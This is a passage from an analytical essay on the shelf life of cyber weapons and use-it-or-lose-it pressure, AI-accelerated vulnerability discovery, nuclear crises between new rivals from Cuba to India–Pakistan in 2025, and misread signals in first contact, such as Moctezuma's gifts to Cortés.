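The owner of a cyber weapon will find it unusually hard to know whether it works, because its target is a particular set of computers that belong to someone else and keep changing. A single software update to those computers may disable the weapon.

Most cyber weapons start from a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an intruder do something the software's makers did not intend. If nobody has released a fix, engineers call the flaw a zero-day. An exploit is code that uses the flaw to get into a computer, and a payload is the code that then does the damage.

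### Why the owner cannot be sure

Attackers usually have to break into the target's systems long before the attack and stay there unnoticed. Unlike an air force inspecting its bombs, they risk discovery each time they check whether the way in is still open. If that risk is 1% per check, an attacker who checks every week for a year has a 59% chance of remaining undetected.

The target also changes for reasons unrelated to the attacker. Tierney, Wilson and colleagues found in *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons* that software makers issued minor updates every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems. Any update might fix the vulnerability or change something the payload depends on.

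A realistic test of a cyber weapon needs a copy of the target, and even a good copy leaves things out. The Stuxnet worm attacked the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, and according to press reports its American and Israeli makers first tried it on centrifuges of the same type. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) reports that the worm temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges and went undetected for 17 months. It then spread beyond the plant, which its makers probably had not expected. Tests on a copy of Natanz could show what the worm did to a centrifuge, but they could not predict where the plant's engineers would take their laptops.

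Using the weapon may show the defender what to repair, but the repair takes time. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* points out that the defender has to notice the attack, find the flaw, work out how to recognise the weapon, and then write and install a patch. Until then, the attacker may be able to use the weapon again, sometimes against the same target.

### When to use a weapon that may expire

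Axelrod and Iliev built a simple model of the owner's decision. Each year the owner sees how much is at stake, *s*, and either uses the weapon or keeps it. Persistence, *P*, is the chance that an unused weapon will still work next year. Stealth, *S*, is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner uses it now. The discount factor *w* reduces the value of later gains, so with *w* = 0.9 a gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain today. *V* is the value of having a working weapon at the start of a year.

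Using the weapon now is worth *s* + *wSV*, and keeping it is worth *wPV*. The owner should therefore use it if

*s* > *wV*(*P* − *S*).

Suppose the stakes each year are set by the roll of a six-sided die, and that *P* is 0.8, *S* is 0.4 and *w* is 0.9. *V* depends on how the owner plans to behave, so Axelrod and Iliev calculated it for every possible threshold. *V* is highest, at 5.77, if the owner uses the weapon whenever the stakes are 3 or more. The rule gives the same answer, because 0.9 × 5.77 × (0.8 − 0.4) is about 2.08, and 3 is the lowest possible stake above that.

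The next table keeps stealth at 0.4 and changes only the persistence.

| Persistence | Value of the weapon | Stakes must exceed | Use it when the stakes are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.76 | 3.65 | 4 or more |
| 0.8 | 5.77 | 2.08 | 3 or more |
| 0.5 | 5.47 | 0.49 | 1 or more |

An owner who expects the weapon to last can wait for an important occasion, but one who thinks it has an even chance of expiring within the year should use it straight away, however little is at stake. This incentive to act early because a capability may soon stop working or be destroyed is called use-it-or-lose-it pressure. Greater stealth also lowers the stakes at which use is worthwhile, but it does so because the owner gives up less by using the weapon.

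In international politics, a few crises matter far more than the rest. If the possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner of the weapon with a persistence of 0.8 should wait until the stakes are at least 8. A country that has suffered only minor attacks therefore cannot conclude that its rivals have no better weapons, since they may be saving them for a larger crisis.

The rule assumes that the weapon works. If the owner thinks it has only an even chance of working, the expected gain from using it today halves, but so does the value of keeping it, so the threshold for using it stays the same. Doubt about whether the weapon works should make the owner wait for higher stakes only if a failed attack would itself harm the owner, for example by provoking retaliation.

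Axelrod and Iliev applied the model to four cases. The one that fitted badly was a trade restriction rather than a cyber attack. In 2010, while Japan was holding a Chinese trawler captain, China stopped exporting rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics. China supplied 97% of the world's exports and could probably have kept that dominance for years. Axelrod and Iliev thought it had wasted this advantage on a minor dispute, because other countries then invested in their own production. But when China restricted rare earth exports again in 2025, it still disrupted foreign car makers. If two specialists could misjudge stealth after the event, a government will find it hard to estimate beforehand.

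### How long stored exploits last

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the American research organisation RAND, contains the best public figures on how long zero-day exploits last. It covers more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016, over half of them still publicly unknown. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average after somebody first found the flaw. About a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Nothing about a flaw reliably indicated whether its exploit would be short-lived or long-lived, so an owner who knew the average could still have little idea how long a particular exploit would last.

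In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the stockpile. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* warns that the sample is small and may be unusual, and that the figure covers only flaws that became public, not those that rival intelligence services found in secret. A rival that finds a flaw in secret might still protect its own computers, and the exploit's owner would not know that it had stopped working against the most important target.

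These figures cast some doubt on Axelrod and Iliev's account of Stuxnet. They thought the worm had low persistence because it relied on four zero-days, and that its makers were therefore under pressure to use it soon. If each zero-day had a 94% chance of lasting another year, independently of the others, the chance that all four would last is about 78%. At the faster rate of loss in the first year and a half, that chance is about 47%. Only the higher estimate would have left its makers time to wait.

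An exploit can also outlive the weapon built around it. Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* that a weapon's life depends on its access to the target and its payload as well as the flaw it exploits, and on how capable the attacker and defender are. He thinks this favours great powers and may help explain why states use cyber capabilities more for spying than for causing damage. Replacing expired weapons is expensive. Tierney and colleagues estimate that the US Marine Corps would have to spend $125 million to $375 million over five years to keep at least five working. The range is wide because they were unsure how long vulnerabilities last or how complex the weapons would be.

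### Faster discovery by AI

Axelrod and Iliev predicted in 2014 that if people searched harder for software flaws, stored exploits would stop working sooner and their owners would use them earlier. They were thinking of human researchers, and different researchers rarely found the same flaw. Over three years, others independently rediscovered only about 3% to 5% of the hundreds of vulnerabilities found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers.

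AI systems now search for software vulnerabilities much faster. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high-severity. A month later it reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic sells these models, but the software's makers confirmed the flaws by fixing them.

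Neither result shows how many of these flaws were in somebody's stockpile. Ablon and Bogart note that automated testing often finds different flaws from manual testing, so an AI system could report hundreds without finding any that a government's best exploits use. At least one overlap has been reported. In July 2025 Google said that its AI agent Big Sleep, using clues from the company's threat analysts, had found a flaw in the database program SQLite that had been known only to attackers.

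An exploit works until the target installs a fix, even if the flaw it uses has already been discovered. Browsers and phones often update within days, but a power station may wait months, and some products no longer have a maker that issues updates. AI is therefore likely to shorten the life of exploits against browsers sooner than that of exploits against old industrial equipment. RAND's average exploit life of 6.9 years comes from data that end in 2016, and nobody has published a comparable figure for 2026.

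AI can also help attackers replace what they lose. Suppose the owner of the weapon with a persistence of 0.8 and a stealth of 0.4 has an even chance of replacing it within a year if it stops working. The chance of having a working weapon next year rises to 0.9 if the owner waits and to 0.7 if the owner uses it now. The best threshold falls from 3 to 2. The owner uses the weapon more readily but is under less pressure to hurry, since there will probably be another one. If AI helps defenders more than attackers, owners will have to hurry.

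### Wargames on nuclear command

Use-it-or-lose-it pressure would be most dangerous if a state could briefly stop its rival from launching nuclear weapons. No such attack is on record, so Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a country in a dispute with an equally strong, nuclear-armed neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour seized a border region. In the second, it invaded and considered being the first to use nuclear weapons.

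The organisers assigned teams at random to four groups. One group had an exploit that could cut off the neighbour's ability to launch, one learned that the neighbour had such an exploit against them, one was in both positions and one was in neither. The handouts described both exploits in nearly the same words, as having a high probability of success but lasting for an unknown time. The teams wrote plans without playing against an opponent or learning the results, which made their choices easier to compare.

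No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, where 9% did, the results were as follows.

| Team's position | Used its exploit | Used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | None supplied | 0% |
| Neither | None supplied | 0% |

Fear of losing control of their weapons did not lead teams to fire them first. Many players whose team had only the vulnerability said it made them more restrained, in some cases because they doubted their own weapons would work. But some teams responded by letting lower-ranking commanders launch, or by automating the launch. Both changes make a nuclear force harder to disable but more likely to launch by accident.

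Having an exploit, by contrast, made teams less cautious. Many combined it with plans to destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces, often with air strikes or special forces. Schneider and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, but using the exploit was not necessarily a mistake, because the players had read in their handout that it would probably work. There is better evidence of overconfidence in the second scenario, where a little over 30% of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans even though the organisers had told them that they had no access to the neighbour's nuclear command system.

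If the groups were about equal in size, roughly nine teams used nuclear weapons. If exploits made no difference, the chance that all nine would have one is about one in 500. But the gap between 21% and 11% is about three teams and could easily be luck.

The game also gave its players a far better weapon than they could expect in reality. Schneider and colleagues say an exploit this powerful is unlikely unless a country runs its nuclear forces through a highly centralised network with very few backups. Lindsay, in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, emphasises that it would be hard to control such a system covertly, and warns that an attempt could cause confusion and miscalculation in a crisis.

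### What happened in Ukraine

Ukraine should have been easier for Russia to understand than most targets, because Russian hackers had cut off electricity in parts of the country in 2015 and 2016. Before the 2022 invasion, many analysts expected them to do much more. But Ukraine had also learned from the earlier attacks.

An hour before Russian troops crossed into Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Russian military intelligence disrupted the satellite network of Viasat, an American company. The attack was probably meant to cut Ukrainian military communications, and also disconnected users in several other European countries. Bateman (2022), in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, traces the dispute over its military effect. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian official, first spoke of "a really huge loss in communications", but later agreed with a colleague that they had no information showing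 that the attack had worsened communications within the military. Ukraine had reasons to play down any damage, and Viasat had its reputation to protect. Even Russia, which could probably tell that the modems had stopped working, may not have known how many Ukrainian units had another way to communicate.

Russia also began the war with a large wave of cyberattacks that erased data. Within several weeks its attacks had fallen sharply in number, impact and novelty. Bateman concludes that the cyberattacks may have helped the initial invasion modestly and did negligible damage after that. Missiles and shells did far more harm to the same kinds of target, including electricity and transport. Two NATO intelligence officials disagreed, writing in April 2022 that cyber operations had been Russia's biggest military success so far. The two views are partly compatible, because the army had just failed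 to take Kyiv and even a modest cyber success could have been Russia's biggest.

Deliberate restraint is a weak explanation for this record. A government that bombs power stations has little reason to spare their computers, although it may leave some networks running to spy on them. Strong defence explains more, since Ukraine had spent years improving its security and foreign companies and governments gave it unprecedented help. But better defences should mainly make attacks fail, and Russia also seems to have launched fewer of them. That suggests a shortage of prepared operations, and Bateman thinks Russia could keep up the necessary pace for weeks at most. The comparison is uncertain, however, because attacks that defenders stop early may never be counted.

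Poor planning probably made the shortage worse. Bateman describes Russia's military as unwilling or unable to fight in the precise way that suits cyber operations. His colleague Gavin Wilde puts more weight on how Russia had organised its cyber forces, which it used mainly for espionage and propaganda. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argued before the invasion that attackers can rarely make a cyber operation fast, powerful and controllable at the same time.

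A later attack supports Maschmeyer's argument. In December 2023 Russian hackers shut down Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, which had about 24 million subscribers, and the company took days to restore full service. Ukrainian officials said the hackers had been inside its network since at least May. The attack was powerful, but it required months of undetected access and did not change the course of the war.

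### Short operations in 2025 and 2026

Countries have since used cyber weapons in much shorter campaigns. American officials said US Cyber Command had supported the June 2025 strikes on Iran, but gave few details. During the same war the group Predatory Sparrow, which many researchers link to Israel, attacked an Iranian bank and destroyed about $90 million in cryptocurrency held by an Iranian exchange. In January 2026, after American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas, President Trump suggested that American technical expertise had turned off the city's lights.

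These cases fit Bateman's view that even the most capable militaries have their greatest cyber successes in tightly limited operations. A short raid can use access that took months to prepare, and it is over before the defender can adapt. But outsiders cannot tell how much the American cyber operations contributed, because the forces involved also used aircraft, jamming and surprise.

### Has the pressure to strike early caused escalation?

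Gartzke and Lindsay described in 2017 how a short-lived exploit could lead to a wider war. An attacker that can blind its enemy for a few hours gains little unless its aircraft and ships are ready to move then. It therefore has a reason to mobilise and then attack before the enemy fixes the vulnerability. Revealing the exploit to get a better settlement is unlikely to work. In the earlier example of a secret weapon, a demonstration was better than war only if the chance of a countermeasure was below one half, and for many exploits that chance would be much higher.

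In the known cases, the pressure to use an exploit before it expires may have affected when governments used their cyber weapons, but no public evidence shows that it led any of them to go to war. Schneider and colleagues reviewed earlier case studies, experiments and wargames and found little or no evidence that cyber operations made crises more violent. After Stuxnet became public, Iran responded with cyber attacks, including one that spread to 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. In 2022 Russia timed the Viasat attack to fit an invasion it had already decided on.

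That record is reassuring about ordinary cyber attacks but provides little evidence about the situation in the wargame. Governments keep their best exploits secret, and a planner's worry that one would soon stop working might not become public for decades. Also, no government is known to have held a reliable exploit against a rival's nuclear command during a serious crisis.

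## How new nuclear rivals learn to manage crises

Even if nobody has a cyber weapon, a government can only guess how a new nuclear rival will behave in the first serious crisis between them. Few pairs of rival states have ever both had nuclear weapons. Some scholars think such rivals become more careful with experience. Others think the danger is obvious from the start, or that experience can make governments bolder.

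### What new rivals do not know

A state has good reason to be vague about what would make it use nuclear weapons. During a standoff with India in 2001–02, the general in charge of Pakistan's arsenal said Pakistan might use them if India took significant parts of its territory, destroyed much of its armed forces, strangled its economy or caused major unrest inside the country. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller cite this list in a chapter of Narang and Sagan (2022), *The Fragile Balance of Terror*. The general did not say how much territory was significant, because a precise answer would have told India how far it could safely go. Pakistan's leaders may not have had a precise answer themselves, in which case spying could not have revealed one.

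It is also hard to predict how a rival's command system will behave on alert. In another chapter of the book, Giles David Arceneaux and Peter Feaver describe Pakistan's system as conditional. The leadership keeps tight control in peacetime but can give local commanders the ability to launch early in a crisis. An opponent that sees crews fitting warheads to missiles might expect an attack and strike first.

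Alerts also change how people read ambiguous information. *A Double-Edged Sword* (Sanaei, 2021) describes how, on 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis, officers on heightened alert treated three unrelated reports as parts of one attack. The hundred Soviet jets reported over Syria were a few aircraft escorting the country's president home, the British aircraft reported shot down there had a mechanical fault, and the unidentified jets reported over Turkey were geese.

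Sanaei's model shows why small differences in control matter. Suppose a rival has challenged a nuclear state and will not back down. Let ρ be the chance that a conventional war turns nuclear without an order from political leaders. If a conventional war is worth *w* to the nuclear state and a nuclear war costs it *C*, fighting is worth

(1 − ρ)*w* − ρ*C*.

Suppose *w* is 10, *C* is 10,000 and conceding is worth zero, all invented values. The state should then fight only if ρ is below about 0.1%. A leader who estimates ρ at 0.05% will fight, while one who estimates it at 0.2% will concede, and no peacetime exercise could show which estimate is right. Sanaei assumes that a state knows its own ρ and wants its rival to overestimate it, but the leaders of a new nuclear state may not know theirs.

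Scholars also disagree about whether states believe nuclear threats. Duck of Minerva contrasts two articles from the same issue of a journal. Matthew Kroenig argues that the state with the larger arsenal will take more risk in a crisis, so its opponent is less likely to expect it to back down. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann find that nuclear weapons do not make a state's threats more credible.

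### Does experience change behaviour?

Horowitz (2009), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, tested the effect of experience on militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. He measured experience by how long a state had had nuclear weapons, and looked at whether the target of a challenge reciprocated with military action of its own. Getting nuclear weapons made states significantly more likely to reciprocate challenges, and made their own challenges more likely to meet a military response. Over time the effect reversed. ("Significantly" means that chance is an unlikely explanation. It does not mean that the effect is large.)

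Horowitz's explanation is that a new nuclear state and its opponents learn by trial and error. At first they do not know which disputes the arsenal will affect, so they test each other, and later they can predict this. In the bargaining model, their estimates converge. This learning need not make the experienced state more restrained. If its neighbours have learned to give way whenever it threatens them, a smaller share of its challenges will meet a military response, however many it makes.

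A rival explanation is that states tend to seek the bomb when they feel threatened, and the threat may later fade for unrelated reasons. The Rising Powers Initiative reports that a state's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to a weapon and drops sharply once it has one, though not below the risk for states that never tried. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear Weapons as Shields*, also found that states with weapons programmes were more prone to crises. In their data on crises from 1945 to 2000, having the bomb had little effect on how many crises occurred, but opponents of nuclear states were more restrained in using violence.

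Good Authority, a political science site, compared how often states got into disputes before and after they acquired nuclear weapons, using data up to 2001. The rate fell for China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and Britain and rose for the Soviet Union and South Africa. The United States had no years without the bomb to compare. But China, India, Israel and Pakistan all fought wars soon after they were founded, and France and Britain were giving up their empires, so their disputes might have declined even without nuclear weapons.

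Military balances change too. Pakistan adopted a more aggressive nuclear posture after it lost American support in 1989, when it could no longer rely on others to offset India's stronger conventional forces. Arsenals also usually become harder to destroy as they grow. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) presents a model in which war becomes much less likely when one side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, because any fighting could then escalate. If the model is right, two rivals might fight more as their arsenals become more secure. Researchers who count only years of possession could mistake the effect of more secure arsenals for an effect of experience, or miss a real effect of experience that it cancels out.

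Bell and Miller doubt that nuclear weapons affect conflict as much as others have claimed. Their *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015) found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs, and neither more nor less prone to smaller clashes. Pairs in which only one state had the bomb had more small clashes, apparently because new nuclear states expanded their interests. LSE (2013) inferred that a nuclear Iran might quarrel more with new opponents in its region than with its old enemies.

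According to Bell and Miller, earlier work had implied that pairs of nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars. Statistical models can produce such absurd figures when one group has no recorded wars, and in the usual lists, whether nuclear pairs have fought any depends on a single case, Kargil in 1999. But with so few cases, a statistically insignificant result doesn't rule out a large effect.

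### Fear, procedures and imitation

The political scientist Michael Cohen thinks that new nuclear powers may behave assertively until a crisis frightens their leaders into restraint. This would explain why a government can take risks for years after getting the bomb and then suddenly become restrained. It also suggests that a leader who has not been frightened may have learned little, and that a successor may have to learn restraint from the beginning.

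Organisations can keep a lesson for longer by writing it into their procedures. The United States had 19 accidents involving nuclear weapons in the 1950s, 12 in the 1960s and only one between 1970 and 1980. The number fell partly because the air force stopped flying bombers with live nuclear weapons on routine alert after crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968. Joseph Nye, an American scholar and official who studied the superpowers' nuclear relationship, stressed this kind of collective learning by people at every level of government, but he found little of it in the arms race itself.

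States can also learn by copying each other, and Jeffrey Knopf has emphasised lessons that rivals come to share. Legal limits and distrust can make this harder. The United States interpreted the Non-Proliferation Treaty as forbidding it from helping Pakistan with the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon. Pakistan might reasonably suspect that American advice on safety was meant to make its weapons harder to use in a crisis. States sometimes copy less cautious policies too. In 2003 India reserved the right to answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons, partly following the American example.

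In their chapter on learning, Bell and Miller argue that nuclear rivals rarely learn lessons that stabilise their relationship. Secrecy keeps the evidence from most of the people who might question a policy. The evidence is also ambiguous, since historians still dispute whether the atomic bombs caused Japan's surrender in 1945. And a government that does learn may conclude that threats work. Their argument is strongest against the belief that time alone will make two nuclear rivals safe. It is weaker as a general claim about learning, because a policy they call aggressive may come from a correct reading of an opponent.

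### Cuba in 1962

In 1962, 13 years after its first nuclear test, the Soviet Union secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. American intelligence had judged this unlikely that September, partly because it would break with Soviet practice. The estimate did not take into account a precedent from 1959, when the Soviets briefly stationed nuclear missiles in East Germany. Khrushchev planned to reveal the missiles in Cuba once they were ready, and wrongly expected President John F. Kennedy to accept them. An American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October, and Kennedy imposed a naval blockade.

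Neither leader fully controlled his own forces. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow, and some of Kennedy's advisers took it for a deliberate escalation. The same day, another U-2 strayed over Siberia. American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Witnesses disagree about how close its captain came to using it. The Americans were also preparing to invade Cuba without knowing that the Soviet troops there had dozens of nuclear warheads for use against a landing.

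The next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey. Because the promise about Turkey stayed secret for years, many Americans thought firmness alone had ended the crisis and did not know that a trade had helped.

During the Cuban missile crisis, letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In response, Washington and Moscow opened a direct teleprinter link, the hotline, in August 1963. Leaders could now explain themselves faster, but the link did not help them predict what a submarine captain was about to do.

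The Cuban missile crisis is the strongest evidence for Cohen's argument. Kennedy and Khrushchev were both badly frightened, and the superpowers never again came as close to war over Cuba or Berlin. Bell and Miller reply that the main disputes behind the crises of those years had been largely settled, which would have calmed relations whatever anyone had learned. The fear did not reliably pass to later leaders. Khrushchev fell from power in 1964, and in October 1969 President Richard Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert as a coercive signal. In 1983, Soviet officials seriously considered whether a NATO exercise was cover for a nuclear attack.

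### Kargil in 1999

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The following February they signed the Lahore Declaration, which committed them to reduce the risk of nuclear accidents and avoid conflict. India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, called the bomb a weapon of self-defence that helps preserve peace. By then Pakistani soldiers, posing as insurgents, were already moving into mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir.

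Most scholars whom Bell and Miller cite think nuclear weapons encouraged Pakistan's 1999 Kargil operation, because its planners expected India to respond slowly for fear of escalation. India responded with artillery, infantry and air strikes, but Prime Minister Vajpayee ordered the aircraft not to cross the Line of Control. Pakistan had correctly expected India to limit the war, but it had also expected India to let it keep the heights it had seized. Pakistan withdrew in July, after fighting that probably killed about a thousand soldiers.

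Even basic facts about the nuclear side of the crisis are in dispute. Bruce Riedel, an American official who attended a meeting between President Bill Clinton and Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, on 4 July, wrote that Clinton confronted Sharif with intelligence that Pakistan was preparing its nuclear missiles, and that Sharif seemed surprised. Pervez Musharraf, then head of the army, later wrote that Pakistan's nuclear capability was not yet operational. If Riedel is right, Sharif did not know what his own command system was doing, whereas Musharraf's account would mean that the Americans were alarmed by something that was not happening.

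In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, T. Negeen Pegahi offers a different account of Kargil and argues that neither side behaved as Kroenig's theory about nuclear superiority predicts.

After Kargil, Pakistan held no official inquiry, largely because its civilian government feared opposition from the military. India appointed a review committee and published much of its report. This openness did not make India the more cautious of the two. Indian officials concluded that they could fight and win a limited war against a nuclear opponent, and began to plan for one. Pakistan made its nuclear weapons more readily available to commanders in a crisis.

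People who held these views mostly saw later crises as confirming them. After gunmen from a Pakistan-based group killed more than 150 people in Mumbai in 2008, India did not retaliate with force, partly for fear of nuclear escalation. In 2016 its troops raided across the Line of Control in Kashmir. In 2019, after a suicide bombing, India became the first nuclear state to bomb another's undisputed territory. Prime Minister Narendra Modi said afterwards that the air force had called Pakistan's nuclear bluff.

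### India and Pakistan in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites, some of them in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province, which India had not attacked since 1971. Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft in a battle that was the first known combat use of its J-10C fighters and PL-15 missiles. Drone and missile attacks followed, and on 10 May India hit several Pakistani air bases. One of them, Nur Khan, is close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Both armies stopped fighting that day.

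After several crises in 25 years, India and Pakistan still faced some of the same uncertainties as new nuclear rivals. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile coming towards Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then said no meeting had taken place. India could have read these conflicting statements as a threat, a bluff or confusion.

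Experience helped in some ways. India announced that its first strikes had avoided military targets, and senior officers arranged the ceasefire over an existing telephone line. But the two sides disagreed about how the crisis had ended. Pakistan thanked the United States for mediating, while India insisted that it had settled the matter directly with Pakistan. If Pakistan expects outsiders to step in next time and India is determined to ignore them, each could escalate further than the other expects.

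Modi said on 12 May that India would not give in to "nuclear blackmail" and had only paused its operations. General Anil Chauhan, India's most senior officer, said that there was a lot of room between conventional operations and the nuclear threshold. His Pakistani counterpart, General Sahir Shamshad Mirza, warned that the fighting had raised the risk of escalation in a future crisis, and that outsiders might have very little time to intervene. All three were addressing the other side as well as their own public, so what the governments bought is better evidence of what they believed. In August Pakistan announced a new army command for conventional rockets. This suggests that Pakistan wants to be able to retaliate forcefully without nuclear weapons, which could make nuclear use less likely but another exchange of missiles more likely.

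Surviving a crisis should not make anyone much more confident. Suppose a government thinks it equally likely that crises with its rival carry a 1% or a 20% risk of nuclear war. After one crisis without nuclear war, the chance that the risk is only 1% rises from 50% to

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.80) ≈ 55%.

After three crises without escalation, the chance that the risk is low is about 65%. Evidence of a near miss should count for more, in the opposite direction. If near misses are eight times as common in the dangerous kind of crisis, seeing one should cut an initial 50% chance that the risk is low to about 11%. Kennedy could not take the nuclear torpedo into account because he did not know about it. A government that hears only how a crisis ended will tend to become too confident. Narang and Sagan attribute the lack of escalation in recent crises largely to luck, which governments have little reason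 to admit.

### Is the danger obvious without experience?

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons are so destructive that any leader can see the danger. *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate* (Knopf, 2002) sets out his argument. Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide or move, and a single one can destroy a city. An attacker that is not certain of finding and destroying every weapon will therefore hold back, and so will a state considering a major conventional war. On this view, a new pair of nuclear rivals needs very little information, because doubt is enough to deter them. But Waltz also wrote that the slow spread of nuclear weapons gives states time to learn to live with them.

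Scott Sagan argues that leaders do not make all the decisions, because armed forces have their own routines and interests. He expects them to lean towards preventive war and to neglect measures that would keep nuclear weapons safe from accidents or surprise attack. In 1979, someone at the American warning centre loaded a training tape into a computer by mistake, and the computer showed a large Soviet attack. Faulty computer chips caused more false alarms the following year, even though the Americans had three decades of practice by then. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan did not retaliate, but it might have if the same accident had happened in May 2025, when the two countries were fighting.

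Waltz's argument holds up well for all-out attacks, which no nuclear state has launched on another. It is less convincing for smaller steps. A leader who judges a nuclear war by its worst case may still approve an air strike that has a 99% chance of ending safely, and then another. Ten such strikes carry a combined risk of almost 10%. Sagan has plenty of evidence of organisations making mistakes, but in every case so far somebody caught the mistake or it did no lasting harm. Arceneaux and Feaver concede that the record so far supports the optimists, since regional nuclear powers have had no accidental or unauthorised use of their weapons.

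The record of crises between nuclear rivals is short. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and only a few pairs of them have come close to fighting. Even 20 independent crises without nuclear use would give 95% confidence only that the risk in each was below about 14%, and repeated crises between India and Pakistan are not independent. The cases can show that fear sometimes produces restraint, that procedures can improve and that governments can learn to take more risks, but not how often each of these happens. Knopf doubts that anything short of several nuclear wars would settle the debate on evidence alone. He adds that a theory can be right more often than its rival and still be a bad guide to policy if the few cases it gets wrong are nuclear wars.

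## First encounters between societies with no shared customs

When two societies with no shared customs first meet, they may be unable to tell a gift from a payment. India and Pakistan, by contrast, ended the fighting in May 2025 over a telephone line that both armies already used. Each side knew what a ceasefire was and could expect the other to know.

The American philosopher David Lewis explained in *Convention* (1969) how signals get their meanings. One of his examples is the code from the American Revolution in which one lantern in a church tower meant that the British were coming by land, and two meant by sea. The opposite code would have worked just as well, as long as the man with the lanterns and the rider watching for them expected each other to use it. A convention, in this sense, is a pattern of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it.

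Suppose that in one society peaceful visitors drum as they arrive, to avoid startling anyone, and raiders come silently. In another, peaceful visitors come quietly and armies drum. Each code works at home, but a peaceful party from the first society will look like an army to the second. With two intentions and two signals there are two possible codes, so two societies that chose theirs at random have an even chance of matching. With four of each there are 24 codes, and the chance of a complete match is one in 24. Real gestures are less arbitrary (an open hand, for example, cannot be holding a weapon), and strangers usually understand each other better than these odds suggest.

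Two people without an agreed code can sometimes coordinate by choosing an answer that stands out to both of them. Thomas Schelling called such an answer a focal point. He asked people in New Haven, Connecticut, where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two had arranged nothing. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. They succeeded because they knew the city in much the same way, whereas strangers (or AI agents trained separately) may each find a different answer obvious. Schelling thought that rivers and old borders could limit wars because they stand out to both sides. But if an army halts at a river to show that it wants nothing on the other side, an enemy who attaches no importance to the river may think the army is tired or preparing to cross.

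### Moctezuma's gold

In April 1519 Hernán Cortés landed on the Gulf coast of Mexico with a few hundred Spaniards. The Mexica, the most powerful people in the region, ruled the Aztec Empire from the island city of Tenochtitlan. Their ruler, Moctezuma, sent the newcomers gold. According to the American Historical Association's *An Overview*, he hoped they would take it and go home, but the gift made Cortés more eager to reach the capital.

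Moctezuma also offered regular payments. In a letter to his king, reproduced in Fitch's *Moctezuma Sends Gold to the Spaniards* (2004), Cortés wrote that six lords had promised a yearly tribute of gold, silver, precious stones, slaves and cloth if he stayed away. Cortés reported the offer as a wish by Moctezuma to become the king's subject.

The Australian historian Inga Clendinnen argued in a 1991 essay that Moctezuma's gifts were displays of wealth and superiority, which the Spaniards misread as signs of weakness. That may be true of the early gifts, but it is less convincing for the tribute. Towns that submitted to the Mexica paid them tribute every year, so both sides knew the practice.

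Cortés also had reasons to report a surrender, whatever he believed. He had sailed from Cuba without the governor's permission and needed a success to excuse it. Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, adds that his king could lawfully annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or were won in a just war. Cortés therefore claimed that Moctezuma had handed over his empire soon after they met. Clendinnen (2014), in *Defeat*, calls the story implausible but crucial to Cortés's political survival. The London Review of Books' *The Conquest of Mexico* suggests that he may have mistaken courtesy for subservience, or that something may have gone wrong in translation. Moctezuma's words reached him through two interpreters, one translating Nahuatl into Maya and the other Maya into Spanish. We cannot tell from Cortés's letters whether he misunderstood Moctezuma or lied about him.

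### The story of the white gods

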